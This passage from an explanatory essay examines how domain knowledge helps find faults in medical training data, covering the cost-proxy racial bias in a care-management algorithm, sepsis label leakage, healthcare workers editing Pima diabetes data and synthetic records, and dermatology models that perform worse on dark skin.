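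Wong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness that affects even the good results. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient whom nobody treated for sepsis cannot count as a sepsis case. If the staff miss a patient's sepsis and the model flags it, the flag is counted as a false alarm. A warning would help these patients most, but more data labelled this way would not show whether the model finds them.

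### Spending in place of need

In the United States, insurers and hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. This help is expensive, so software picks the candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Its developer had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost in the following year, using cost as a proxy label for how much care the patient would need. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra help and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%.

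The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The program did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The disparity arose because hospitals and doctors spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons such as difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination.

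Exact predictions can produce an unfair result. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people are equally ill, but each condition leads to $2,000 of spending in group A and only $1,200 in group B.

| Conditions per person | People in each group | Yearly cost in group A | Yearly cost in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | $12,000 | $7,200 |
| 4 | 20 | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| 1 | 70 | $2,000 | $1,200 |

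Each person's costs are the same every year, so a model given last year's bills predicts this year's perfectly without data on anyone's group. The programme has 20 places. If the hospital ranks people by predicted cost, all 20 places go to group A, with ten going to the people who have six conditions and ten to people who have four. The ten people in group B who have six conditions get no places. If the hospital ranks people by need, each group gets ten places.

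In general, if spending is a fixed amount per condition, a for group A and b for group B, two people have the same predicted cost when

conditions in B / conditions in A = a / b

Here a/b is 1.67, so a person in group B needs ten conditions to get the score that a person in group A gets with six. Comparing the predictions with the labels would show no error.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the real program with a simulated even-handed one. In the simulation, they replaced the healthier White patients just above the top-3% cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

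That simulation used each patient's race and actual health, so it could measure the gap but not replace the program. For a more practical test, which was data-centric in the strict sense, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same features and changed only the label.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
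|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores. The developer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with Obermeyer's team to test a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%.

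Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the racial bias in its scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same group would have given 26.9%. Although other factors, such as where patients lived, also affected enrolment, the doctors' individual reviews raised the share of Black patients much less than changing the label would have.

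### Why the data alone cannot reveal the fault

In all three cases, the damage came from something that the records did not state. It is possible to make this into an argument that no check internal to the data could have found it:

1. An internal check works only with the recorded values, the labels and the model's predictions. It uses no knowledge of what the columns mean or how the values got there.
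2. Different histories can produce identical records.
3. Those histories call for different decisions about the model.
4. Given identical records, a check always returns the same verdict.

It follows that no internal check can be right about every history.

A program that has only the data cannot tell whether these records are misleading, because the same records could have arisen for other reasons. The pneumonia records would look the same if asthma, or some medicine for it, protected the lungs, and then the model's advice to send asthma patients home would be sound. In the spending example, group B might have milder forms of each disease and so be healthier than its list of conditions suggests, in which case its members should get lower scores. An antibiotics column might record preventive treatment that began long before anyone suspected sepsis, which would make it a legitimate feature.

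The reasoning is valid, and it explains why confident learning would not help here, since the labels agreed with those of similar examples. But the conclusion assumes that an internal check can use only the data the model's developers looked at, and real datasets often contain more. Sepsis records include the time of every order. The insurance claims behind the spending program included diagnoses, so the developers could have counted each patient's conditions and compared the count with the cost.

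That comparison would have shown that the two columns differ for Black patients, but not which one better reflects need, since diagnoses also depend on access to a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues made their case much stronger with blood tests and blood pressure readings, which measure illness more directly. Somebody had to know that these readings were better evidence of need than a bill, so finding such faults takes knowledge from outside the data. This does not show that the knowledge has to come from a clinician.

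### Could anything replace the clinician?

Outside data can sometimes expose the misleading rule. If another hospital had treated asthma patients like other pneumonia patients, its death rates would have contradicted the rule without any doctor's help. But if every hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, a second dataset will show the same pattern. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would settle the question, but, as Caruana and colleagues point out, such an experiment is usually unethical.

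Causal methods try to estimate from ordinary records what would have happened under different treatment. For pneumonia, the target would be

P(death | asthma, other features, treated at home)

To estimate this, researchers need some asthma patients who stayed at home, and records of whatever led doctors to treat patients differently. If no asthma patients stayed at home, no formula can supply the missing outcomes. Identifying what influenced the doctors also requires knowledge of hospital practice. Caruana and colleagues thought adding causal analysis to their models would be very useful but "difficult".

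The medical knowledge a model needs may already be written down. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, 2024) reviews ways to build medical rules, normal ranges and causal diagrams into a model, and shows in a diabetes prediction study that this can improve accuracy, particularly when data are scarce. A program with a list of known risk factors could have flagged the asthma rule, and so could a layperson who found it odd. But neither would have known that asthma patients went straight to intensive care, and without that explanation a team could not be sure whether the rule was an error or a discovery.

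Routine audits are the reply with the most evidence behind it. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that developers should run a basic set of audits before a product reaches patients. This can work well once somebody has designed the right audit. The spending program's developer reproduced the bias in its own data, and Dutta and colleagues adopted Kamran and colleagues' method of discarding scores produced after the doctors' first orders. Both audits consist mostly of a few database queries.

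An audit that uses the wrong measure is worse than none, however, because it gives false reassurance. The spending program would have passed a check that compared predicted with actual costs for each race. Sepsis audits have a smaller version of this problem, because someone has to decide which orders show that a doctor suspects sepsis.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which clinical action is taken as the sign that staff have recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues write that their model did not get significantly worse when they counted only predictions from before that point. This holds for cultures and antibiotics under the Sepsis-3 definition, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Some of that fall may have occurred because the comparison covered a sicker group, in which sepsis is harder to pick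 out. A second measure of accuracy, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients tested, went up from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests such a difference. At Wong and colleagues' four health systems, the same restriction lowered the AUROC by 0.02 at most. Doctors also order lactate tests for patients who are very ill for other reasons, so someone who knows how a particular hospital uses the test has to judge which figure describes the model's value there.

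## Healthcare workers edit the training data of a diabetes model

Specialists found the asthma and sepsis faults by studying particular models closely. Aditya Bhattacharya of KU Leuven in Belgium and his colleagues asked whether ordinary healthcare workers could improve a model in 10 or 15 minutes with simple tools for editing its training data.

Bhattacharya (2024) writes in *Towards Directive Explanations* that improving training data is not straightforward "without thorough domain knowledge", and that doctors and nurses can identify biases in medical records because they understand the records better than developers do. His group's experiments started from this view and come closer to testing it than a case study can, because many people worked on the same task with the same data.

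### The Pima diabetes data

The experiments used the *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990), which researchers have shared for decades. This dataset from the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases describes 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, from a population near Phoenix, Arizona. Its eight variables are age, number of pregnancies, diastolic blood pressure, body mass index (BMI), the thickness of a skin fold on the upper arm, a score for family history of diabetes, and the levels of glucose and insulin two hours into a glucose tolerance test. The label is positive for 268 women and negative for 500. A woman counts as diabetic if her two-hour glucose reached 200 mg/dl at any survey examination, or if doctors found diabetes during routine care.

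The institute describes the data as having no missing values, but many recorded values are impossible. *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models* points out that nobody can live with a glucose level of zero. These zeros evidently stand for missing measurements.

| Variable | Women with a zero | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 374 | 48.7% |
| Skin fold | 227 | 29.6% |
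| Blood pressure | 35 | 4.6% |
| BMI | 11 | 1.4% |
| Glucose | 5 | 0.7% |

The zeros distort the data considerably. The average insulin level is 79.8 units with them and about 156 without them.

Most of these faults take little medical training to recognize. A layperson can see that a BMI of zero is impossible and that zero pregnancies is a normal value. An insulin value of zero is harder to judge, because a layperson might take it as a sign of diabetes.

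Repairing the zeros correctly requires knowledge of machine learning as well as medicine. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* describes replacing each zero with the median for the patient's own outcome group, and *A Machine Learning Framework for Pathway-Driven Therapeutic Target Discovery in Metabolic Disorders* (2025) does much the same. Suppose the median insulin level is 170 among women with diabetes and 100 among the others. Nearly half the women then receive one of these two numbers, which leaks the label. A doctor might well approve the repair, because both numbers are medically plausible.

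The University of California's data repository had stopped offering the dataset by 2019, according to *UAFS* (2019), but other sites such as Kaggle still carried it. Sirocchi and colleagues, who also used it in a diabetes study, mention ethical concerns about how the data were collected. Bhattacharya's group chose the dataset because of its faults, expecting healthcare workers to recognize them and build a better model.

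### Two ways to edit the data

The manual tool let participants switch off any of the eight variables and use sliders to set a lower and upper limit for each. For example, they could remove blood pressure if they thought it was unimportant, or exclude patients over 80 if they distrusted those patients' records.

The automatic tool listed problems in the data, such as outliers, closely correlated variables, skewed distributions and too few diabetic patients. It estimated how much each problem lowered the quality of the data and showed what a correction would change. The participant chose which problems to correct, and standard algorithms made the corrections. One of these, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of the rarer class. After an edit with either tool, the system retrained the model and displayed its new accuracy.

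Neither tool let participants correct an individual measurement or diagnosis. The group later allowed such corrections in an experiment with synthetic patient records. To remove the insulin zeros by hand, a participant had to drop the insulin variable or raise its lower limit, which would exclude 374 women.

### What participants needed to see

For the first experiment in *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 volunteers through the Faculty of Health Science at the University of Maribor in Slovenia. They were healthcare assistants, paramedics, trainees and registered nurses with experience of diabetes care. The analysis covers the 70 who finished the task and answered every question, 63 of whom were under 30.

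Each participant used one of three dashboards, assigned at random. The first showed the distribution of each variable in the training data, warnings about extreme values and an overall data quality score. The second showed the model's main decision rules and the importance of each variable. The third combined the two. Everyone had both editing tools and 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as far as possible from its initial 80%.

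Of the 18 participants with the combined dashboard, 16 (88.8%) improved the model's accuracy. The paper gives success rates of 59.25% for the data dashboard and 40% for the model dashboard, but these do not fit its stated group sizes of 25 and 27, since 59.25% of 25 people is 14.8. Swapping the two sizes resolves the mismatch, giving 16 of 27 and 10 of 25. A technical report by Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023), *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, also puts the data dashboard slightly ahead, so the error is probably in the group sizes rather than the percentages. The difference in final accuracy between the data and model dashboard groups was not statistically significant.

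The researchers also counted how many attempts with each tool raised the accuracy above its starting value and how long participants spent hovering over the controls for each success.

| Dashboard | Successful attempts, manual | Successful attempts, automatic | Seconds per success, manual | Seconds per success, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 64% | 43% | 17.7 | 61.6 |
| Model | 46% | 34% | 42.2 | 62.3 |
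| Combined | 75% | 59% | 15.3 | 33.1 |

Manual edits succeeded more often than automatic corrections in every group. But participants chose when to use each tool, so this was not a controlled comparison. A participant might have tried the automatic corrections first, while still learning the system, or only after running out of ideas.

The dashboards were assigned at random, so that comparison should be more reliable, and it complicates the case for domain expertise. All three groups were healthcare workers with similar backgrounds, yet their success rates ranged from 40% to 88.8%. Most people with the model dashboard could not improve the score with medical knowledge alone and also needed information about what was in the dataset.

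However, dropouts may partly explain the combined dashboard's lead. If the 92 volunteers started in three equal groups of about 31, the combined group lost about 13 people and the other two lost about 10 in total. Participants also rated the combined dashboard the most demanding to use, so those who struggled with it may have given up, leaving the more capable ones in the analysis. If everyone who left counted as a failure, the combined group's success rate would fall to about 52%, the same as the data group's.

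Another 30 healthcare workers, ten for each dashboard, tried the system and gave interviews. One inferred from the extreme values that something might be wrong with the system rather than the patients, which is correct for the zeros. Another said that some endocrine specialists might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes, but nurses do not. A nurse who acted on that view would have removed the variable with the most missing values in this dataset, though not because the values were missing.

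Fourteen of the 30 interviewees valued the flexibility of manual editing. Twelve found the automatic corrections faster and easier but harder to understand.

### Manual against automatic editing

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) then compared the two tools in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All said they had experience with diabetic patients and were familiar with the variables. They were randomly assigned, 37 to the manual tool and 37 to the automatic one. Everyone saw the combined dashboard and had ten minutes to improve a new model trained on the Pima data.

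| Outcome | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who improved the accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Success per attempt | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The gap between 84% and 67% amounts to about six people, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The accuracy scores themselves provide stronger evidence. The researchers compared them with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every manual participant with every automatic one. The manual participant had the higher score in 1,054 of the 37 × 37 = 1,369 pairs, or 77%, counting each tie as half. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

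Manual editing took more clicks, but the two groups did not differ significantly in hovering time or in how often they retrained the model. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly within either one. After the task, participants who edited by hand scored better than before on a test of how the system worked, but their improvement was not significantly larger than the automatic group's.

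Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend giving healthcare experts more control over training data, ideally in a system that combines both tools. One research group ran all these experiments on one dataset, and there seems to be no independent replication.

### Would people without medical training do as well?

In the 2025 experiment, healthcare workers who could choose variables and ranges reached higher scores than those who could only accept corrections. This supports the conclusion that greater control helped, but showing that medical knowledge produced the advantage would also require results from people without that knowledge using the same tools.

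| Participants | Manual tool | Automatic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | 84% improved the accuracy | 67% improved the accuracy |
| People without medical training | Not tested | Not tested |

If laypeople also reached 84% with the manual tool, the advantage would come from the tool. If they did no better by hand than with the automatic corrections, medical knowledge would be the likely explanation. Without the second row, the experiment cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of knowledge.

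Laypeople might be expected to do fairly well, because the dashboard showed which variables had extreme values, and the task description in the first study mentioned keeping only relevant variables without data issues and filtering out abnormal values. A careful person could follow these hints without knowing anything about diabetes. A computer could even retrain the model on every combination of the eight variables, since there are only 255 with at least one variable included, and pick the one with the highest score.

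The automatic tool may also have been a weak baseline. It was designed to improve the data's quality score, while the participants were asked to raise the model's accuracy, and these goals can conflict. Suppose the test set has 154 women, 54 of them diabetic. A model that correctly identifies 30 of the diabetic women and 93 of the other 100 is right 123 times, or 80%. Adding artificial diabetic patients to the training data might lead the model to identify 40 of the diabetic women but only 80 of the others, making it right 120 times, or 78%. This correction would count as a failure in the experiment, although a clinic that wants to catch diabetes early might prefer the second model.

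One finding does suggest that domain knowledge helps. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024), which describes the system, reports that people with more experience in their field were more confident and effective with manual editing. The paper gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how large this effect was or whether age or familiarity with computers could explain it. Most participants were also early in their careers. In the 2025 experiment, 60 of the 74 were in their twenties, so it tested working knowledge more than the "thorough" kind.

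Sirocchi and colleagues' results on the Pima data also support using medical knowledge, but they took that knowledge from published sources and did not need clinicians to edit records.

Other research has not filled the gap. *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (2023) compares people with and without machine learning expertise, rather than domain expertise, and concludes that machine learning experts are not an adequate stand-in for other users. *Clarify* (2024) presents a tool that lets non-experts correct a model's misconceptions in plain language, but it does not show whether they could replace a nurse in editing medical records. Such comparisons may be rare. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) reviews 112 machine learning publications that involved experts or non-experts, and only 16 discussed both. Nearly half gave no explicit criteria for distinguishing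 the two.

### Tuning to a visible test score

A second problem affects both tools. In the first study, the dashboard showed the model's accuracy on the test set. Participants could edit the data, check the score, edit again and finally return to the highest-scoring version, as instructed. The 2025 experiment appears to have worked the same way. The test set therefore served as a validation set, and no unused patient data remained to test whether the chosen edits really helped.

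The risk depends on the size of the test set, which the *EXMOS* paper does not state. If the test set was 20% of the data, a common choice, it had 154 women, and each would account for 0.65 percentage points of accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score between 77% and 83% on a test set this small. Such noise may explain why one of the group's models, a logistic regression, scored 76% on its training data and 79% on the test data. Models usually do worse on new patients, so these test patients were probably easier to classify than average.

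A short calculation shows how easily luck can look like improvement. Suppose an edit makes the model neither better nor worse overall, but changes its predictions for 10 of the 154 test patients. Each change is equally likely to correct a mistake or create one. The score rises if at least six of the ten changes are corrections, which happens 38% of the time. If a participant tries k such edits and their effects are independent,

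chance of at least one apparent improvement = 1 − (1 − 0.38)ᵏ

This is 76% for three edits and 91% for five. Success rates of 67% and 84% could therefore occur even if no edit had any real value.

The groups retrained about equally often, so retrying alone would not explain why the manual group did better. But the effect of luck also depends on how many predictions each edit changes. An edit that changes 10 predictions at random typically moves the score by about 2 points, and one that changes 40 moves it by about 4. If manual edits changed more predictions than automatic ones, the best of several manual scores would tend to be higher even without any medical knowledge. The published results do not show which tool changed more predictions.

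The success rate per attempt is harder to attribute to chance. Manual attempts beat the starting score 71% of the time, whereas useless edits would beat it less than half the time. However, the attempts were not independent. A participant who gained five correct predictions by luck and then made a small adjustment would probably still be above the starting score, so the adjustment would count as another success.

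The papers describe the filters as changing the training data, but they don't make clear whether the same limits also removed patients from the test set. If they did, a participant could raise the score by excluding difficult cases. Suppose the model is right about 123 of 154 patients, and a filter removes 30 borderline patients, 15 of whom the model had classified correctly. The model would then be right about 108 of the remaining 124, and its accuracy would rise from 80% to 87% even though none of its predictions had improved. The group has published its code, so an outsider could check whether the filters changed the test set.

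*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) gives an idea of how much such mistakes can matter by comparing proper testing with several kinds of leakage on eight datasets. Choosing variables with access to the test data raised the measured accuracy by 1.85 points on average. The AUROC did not change on a breast cancer dataset but rose by 0.05 on a small artificial one. These figures are only a rough guide because a program selected the variables, whereas Bhattacharya's participants reacted to a score. Still, an inflation of two points would be important in an experiment where any increase counts as a success.

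Models can be tested properly even on small datasets. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) uses records from only 400 patients. The researchers set the test patients aside before filling in missing values, selecting variables or comparing models, and used the test set only once, after shortlisting models. They also found a record whose entries had shifted one column to the right, and fixed it with a simple rule that required no knowledge of kidney disease.

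Bhattacharya's group could have shown participants a validation score and kept the test set hidden. Because the system stores users' settings, someone could still partly check the results by retraining the model with each participant's final settings on many new random splits of the 768 women. The new splits would include the original test patients, so some chance gains would remain, but edits that only suited those patients would lose most of their advantage.

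### Fear of harmful edits

Some participants worried about the power the manual tool gave them. Six of the ten interviewees with the model dashboard feared that wrong edits could lead to poor predictions. A participant in the 2025 experiment wrote that "incorrect changes can be too risky" when people work directly on medical data. Others became sceptical after their own edits made the model worse.

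These fears are reasonable, and the score on the dashboard offers limited protection. If someone excludes all patients over 80, the model learns nothing about them, but the score will barely drop if the test set contains few such patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that direct control over training data may introduce bias or lead to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns that do not recur in new patients. They also leave open whether healthcare experts should prioritize higher accuracy or better data.

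Interviewees suggested letting nurses decide on edits as a group, or having a panel of nurses and doctors review each proposed change. The researchers adopted this idea, recommending peer approval with AI specialists taking part. They also propose keeping a record of all edits so that users can return to an earlier version, and warning users when an edit removes a large share of the patients from the training data.

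Peer approval could catch the exclusion of older patients if the panel asks for the reason behind each edit. A panel that looks only at the accuracy score would approve edits that raised it by chance along with useful ones. Letting people undo edits protects against obvious damage but has a similar drawback, because people who keep every edit that raises the score and undo every edit that lowers it also favor chance improvements. Both safeguards would work better with a hidden test set, and neither experiment tested them.

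## Clinicians correct synthetic patient records

The healthcare workers who edited the Pima data with the manual tool could only remove variables and patients, which does not fix representation bias, where a dataset includes too few people from some groups. Bhattacharya's group worked on this problem next. The best remedy is to collect more records from the underrepresented groups. When that is too slow or expensive, developers often use software to generate synthetic records.

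In *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) argue that a "lack of thorough domain knowledge" often limits such remedies. They propose that experts choose which synthetic patients the software should generate and then correct the records. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) tried this with 35 healthcare workers.

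### Measuring who is missing

The group uses two measures. Suppose a variable divides the patients into subgroups with n₁, n₂, … records. Then

representation rate of subgroup i = nᵢ / max(n₁, n₂, …)

Coverage requires each subgroup i to have at least a minimum number of records, m (nᵢ ≥ m). The group's example is a dataset of 900 patients: 500 with a mild form of a disease, 150 with a moderate form and 250 with a severe form. The representation rates are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. If m is 200, the moderate subgroup does not meet the minimum.

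Both measures only count records. A team could copy each moderate patient's record until there were 500, which would raise the rate to 1.0 without adding any information about them. The measures also consider each variable separately. A dataset of 500 men over 50 and 500 women under 50 has perfect rates for both sex and age but contains no women over 50. Some participants noticed this gap and asked for a way to compare variables in pairs or look up a specific kind of patient.

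### How a program invents patients

The experiment used CTGAN, a program designed for tables by Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (2019). CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the critic learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce records that the critic cannot tell from real ones.

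The critic may not detect that the generator never produces a rare category, because the omission hardly changes the data as a whole. CTGAN therefore picks a column at random in each training step, picks one of its values, and requires the generator to produce a record with that value. The chance of picking a value is proportional to the logarithm of its frequency. In the example above, this raises the share of moderate patients from 17% to 30% when the program picks the severity column.

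The finished generator can recreate the original mix of patients:

P(record) = Σₖ P(record | group k) × P(group k)

To reduce representation bias, a team raises P(group k) for a sparse group and leaves the other factor unchanged. The program can then generate any number of moderate patients, but they still reflect what it learned from 150 real ones, plus anything it carried over from the other groups.

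With so few examples, the program can combine values that do not belong together. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an invented patient recorded as obese but with a BMI below 18, which is underweight. Suppose 20% of a group are obese and 10% have a BMI below 18. A program that drew the two columns independently would give 2% of its patients both. CTGAN should do better because it generates all the columns together, but it conditions on only one categorical column at a time. According to *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), this can make combinations of several variables hard to capture.

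A one-line rule would remove the obese patients with a BMI of 17, so nobody needs to read 5,000 records to find them. The group's other example, high cholesterol with unusually low blood pressure, is harder to correct. Such patients are uncommon but they exist, so a rule that deleted them all would create a new gap in the data. Deciding how many the data should include takes medical knowledge or better data.

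### The experiment

The participants, recruited through Prolific, were 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other healthcare workers, such as paramedics and medical researchers. All had at least six months' experience with diabetic patients. The model predicted type 2 diabetes from 17 variables. It was trained on a dataset of 4,303 patient records and was 93% accurate.

Participants had up to 30 minutes to raise the representation and coverage scores without lowering the model's accuracy or the quality of the data. They chose which groups needed more patients and how many to add, and CTGAN generated the records. They could then edit or delete individual records before retraining the model.

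Of the 35 participants, 31 improved both scores, by an average of about 4% for representation and 6% for coverage. Twenty-four raised the model's accuracy, by an average of 2.1%, and the other 11 left it unchanged. Nobody lowered it, which is partly to be expected because participants could see the new accuracy and discard a bad attempt.

For comparison, the researchers had a program search for the CTGAN settings that gave the highest representation and coverage scores. The resulting model was 93.8% accurate. The paper reports that the participants' average was 1.3% higher, but its other figures imply a smaller lead.

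| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original records | 93% |
| With records from the automatic search | 93.8% |
| Average of all 35 participants (calculated) | about 94.4% |
| Average of the 24 who improved the model (calculated) | about 95.1% |

The 24 people who improved the model gained an average of 2.1 points, and the other 11 gained none. The average gain across all 35 was therefore 1.4 points, about 0.6 more than the automatic search achieved. A lead of 1.3 points fits only the 24 who improved the model. The significance tests also support the smaller figure. Each compares the same 35 scores with a fixed number, so the t values should be proportional to the average differences. The t values are 7.35 against the original model and 3.3 against the automatic search, which implies a lead of about 0.7 points over the search. The participants still did significantly better than the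 search.

Clinicians who improved the model made over 28% more edits to diagnostic measures, such as blood sugar and cholesterol, than those who did not, although the two groups made a similar number of edits overall. The researchers infer that CTGAN made more mistakes in these variables and that correcting them raised the model's accuracy.

Some participants asked for far too many records, a few for more than 50,000. When they requested more patients than the group really had, the original model was less accurate on the synthetic ones. The researchers take this as a sign of faulty records, and they found many outliers among them. But a model affected by representation bias would also do badly on realistic patients from a group with little data. To help participants find errors, the dashboard showed the original model's prediction and confidence for each synthetic patient. Someone who edits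 records until that model predicts them accurately may only be making them resemble the patients it already predicts well.

### More correlation, lower quality score

The overall data quality score fell, which surprised the researchers. The score weights several faults equally, including outliers and correlated variables. Outliers became less common, but correlations between variables increased enough to lower the score.

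Participants considered the stronger correlations realistic. One had corrected synthetic patients with a very low BMI and very high blood pressure, reasoning that thin patients generally have low blood pressure. Another said that most patients with diabetes share findings such as a BMI above 30 and raised blood pressure. If they are right, the corrections improved the data but worsened the score, and a team that relied on the score would have wrongly reversed them.

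However, the researchers did not check the edited records against new real patients. Some thin people have high blood pressure, and some people with diabetes are not overweight. If clinicians edited every such record towards the typical case, the model would have even less information about unusual patients, whom datasets often lack.

### Did medical knowledge make the difference?

Physicians achieved significantly higher representation scores than nurses and other healthcare workers, but not higher coverage scores. They requested patients across all kinds of variables, whereas nurses paid less attention to diagnostic measures and the other healthcare workers to lifestyle. Participants with more than five years' experience of diabetes care scored higher on both representation and coverage.

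The model's final accuracy did not differ significantly by participants' role or experience. The groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected, but if deeper medical knowledge led to better corrections, the most experienced participants should have had the most accurate models.

A high representation score is also weak evidence of medical skill, because participants raised it by requesting more patients in the sparse categories, which the dashboard highlighted. Participants who scored well on a test of what representation bias means, a concept from statistics rather than medicine, also achieved better representation and coverage. They took the test after the task, so they may have learned the concept by doing the task well.

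The automatic search was a weak baseline because it aimed only for high representation and coverage, while participants could also see the accuracy and repair individual records. A fairer baseline would have searched for the highest accuracy on a validation set and rejected records that broke a list of medical rules. Like the group's earlier diabetes experiments, the study included no participants without medical training. Bhattacharya and colleagues say they did not aim to show that domain experts are better at this task than AI experts.

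The study also reports the model's overall accuracy rather than its accuracy for the sparse groups. So the experiment shows that healthcare workers can add synthetic patients without harming overall accuracy, but it gives little support to the claim that a lack of domain knowledge is what holds such work back.

### Synthetic patients without a clinician

Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, measured how adding synthetic patients affected predictions for an under-represented group. They used intensive care records of sepsis patients, most of whom were White, to predict whether a patient's last blood lactate reading would exceed a clinical threshold. They generated synthetic records of Black patients, without clinicians editing them, until there were as many Black patients as White. They then tested the model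 on real patients the generator had not been trained on.

| Training data | AUROC, White patients | AUROC, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.652 | 0.569 |
| Real and synthetic records | 0.643 | 0.620 |

The gap shrank from 0.083 to 0.025, mostly because predictions for Black patients improved. This is direct evidence that reducing representation bias doesn't require experts to correct the generated data, but the predictions were still poor for both groups. Marchesi and colleagues want clinicians to help decide how to judge synthetic records, and they advise confirming any finding on real data.

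Realistic detail in synthetic records may matter less than it seems. In *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026) drew small samples from 13 health datasets, added synthetic records and tested the resulting models on 10,000 real records from each dataset. For LightGBM, the kind of model used in the healthcare workers' experiment, adding records generated by language models raised the AUROC by 0.076 with 50 real records, but by only 0.008 with 350. For TabPFN, a newer model already trained on many artificial tables, no generator did significantly better than copying real records at random.

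Huet-Dastarac and colleagues conclude that synthetic records do not have to be perfectly faithful to be useful for prediction. If so, correcting them one by one may help little. They recommend copying for TabPFN, partly because it cannot introduce misleading patients. However, their datasets were all small, so the result may not fully apply to representation bias, where a large dataset can have a few sparse groups.

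Software is also taking over dataset balancing. *SynthCraft* describes an AI assistant that generated records until every ethnic group in a US health survey had the same number of records. But equal numbers do not guarantee sound records. *MedEqualizer* (2025) warns that generators can copy or amplify bias in their training data. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, a study with Aboriginal women in Australia, adds that synthetic data cannot replace real diversity, testing on outside data, or a community's consent.

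### Real patients with darker skin

A real patient can contradict what both the generator and the clinician expect, but finding such patients can take a long search. In dermatology, most image collections show mainly light skin. To test models on a wider range, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for patients with dark skin who had had a biopsy (a laboratory examination of a skin sample). They matched these patients with light-skinned patients of similar ages who had, where possible, the same diagnosis.

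The early version of the collection contained 440 usable images, including 207 of dark skin and 208 of light skin. Dermatologists confirmed each patient's skin type, and a dermatologist and a specialist in skin pathology turned the laboratory findings into labels. The team then tested three models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant.

| Model | AUROC on its original test images | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
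|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it detected 23% of the cancers on dark skin and 69% of those on light skin. The labels are unusually reliable because they come from biopsies, but this also makes the test harder, since doctors rarely biopsy obviously harmless lesions.

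Daneshjou and colleagues also tried a model-centric remedy. They retrained DeepDerm on its old images with three methods designed to make it perform evenly across groups, but the gap remained. The old images had no skin-tone labels, so the methods used each image's source instead, which may partly explain the failure.

New data worked better. The team's final paper, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), reports that further training on the new images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. It also reports that dermatologists do worse on images of dark skin and uncommon diseases. If they labelled such images by eye, or judged synthetic ones, they could add systematic errors for the patients the data were meant to help. The experts therefore contributed most by finding the right patients and interpreting their biopsies,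 rather than by saying what a typical case should look like.

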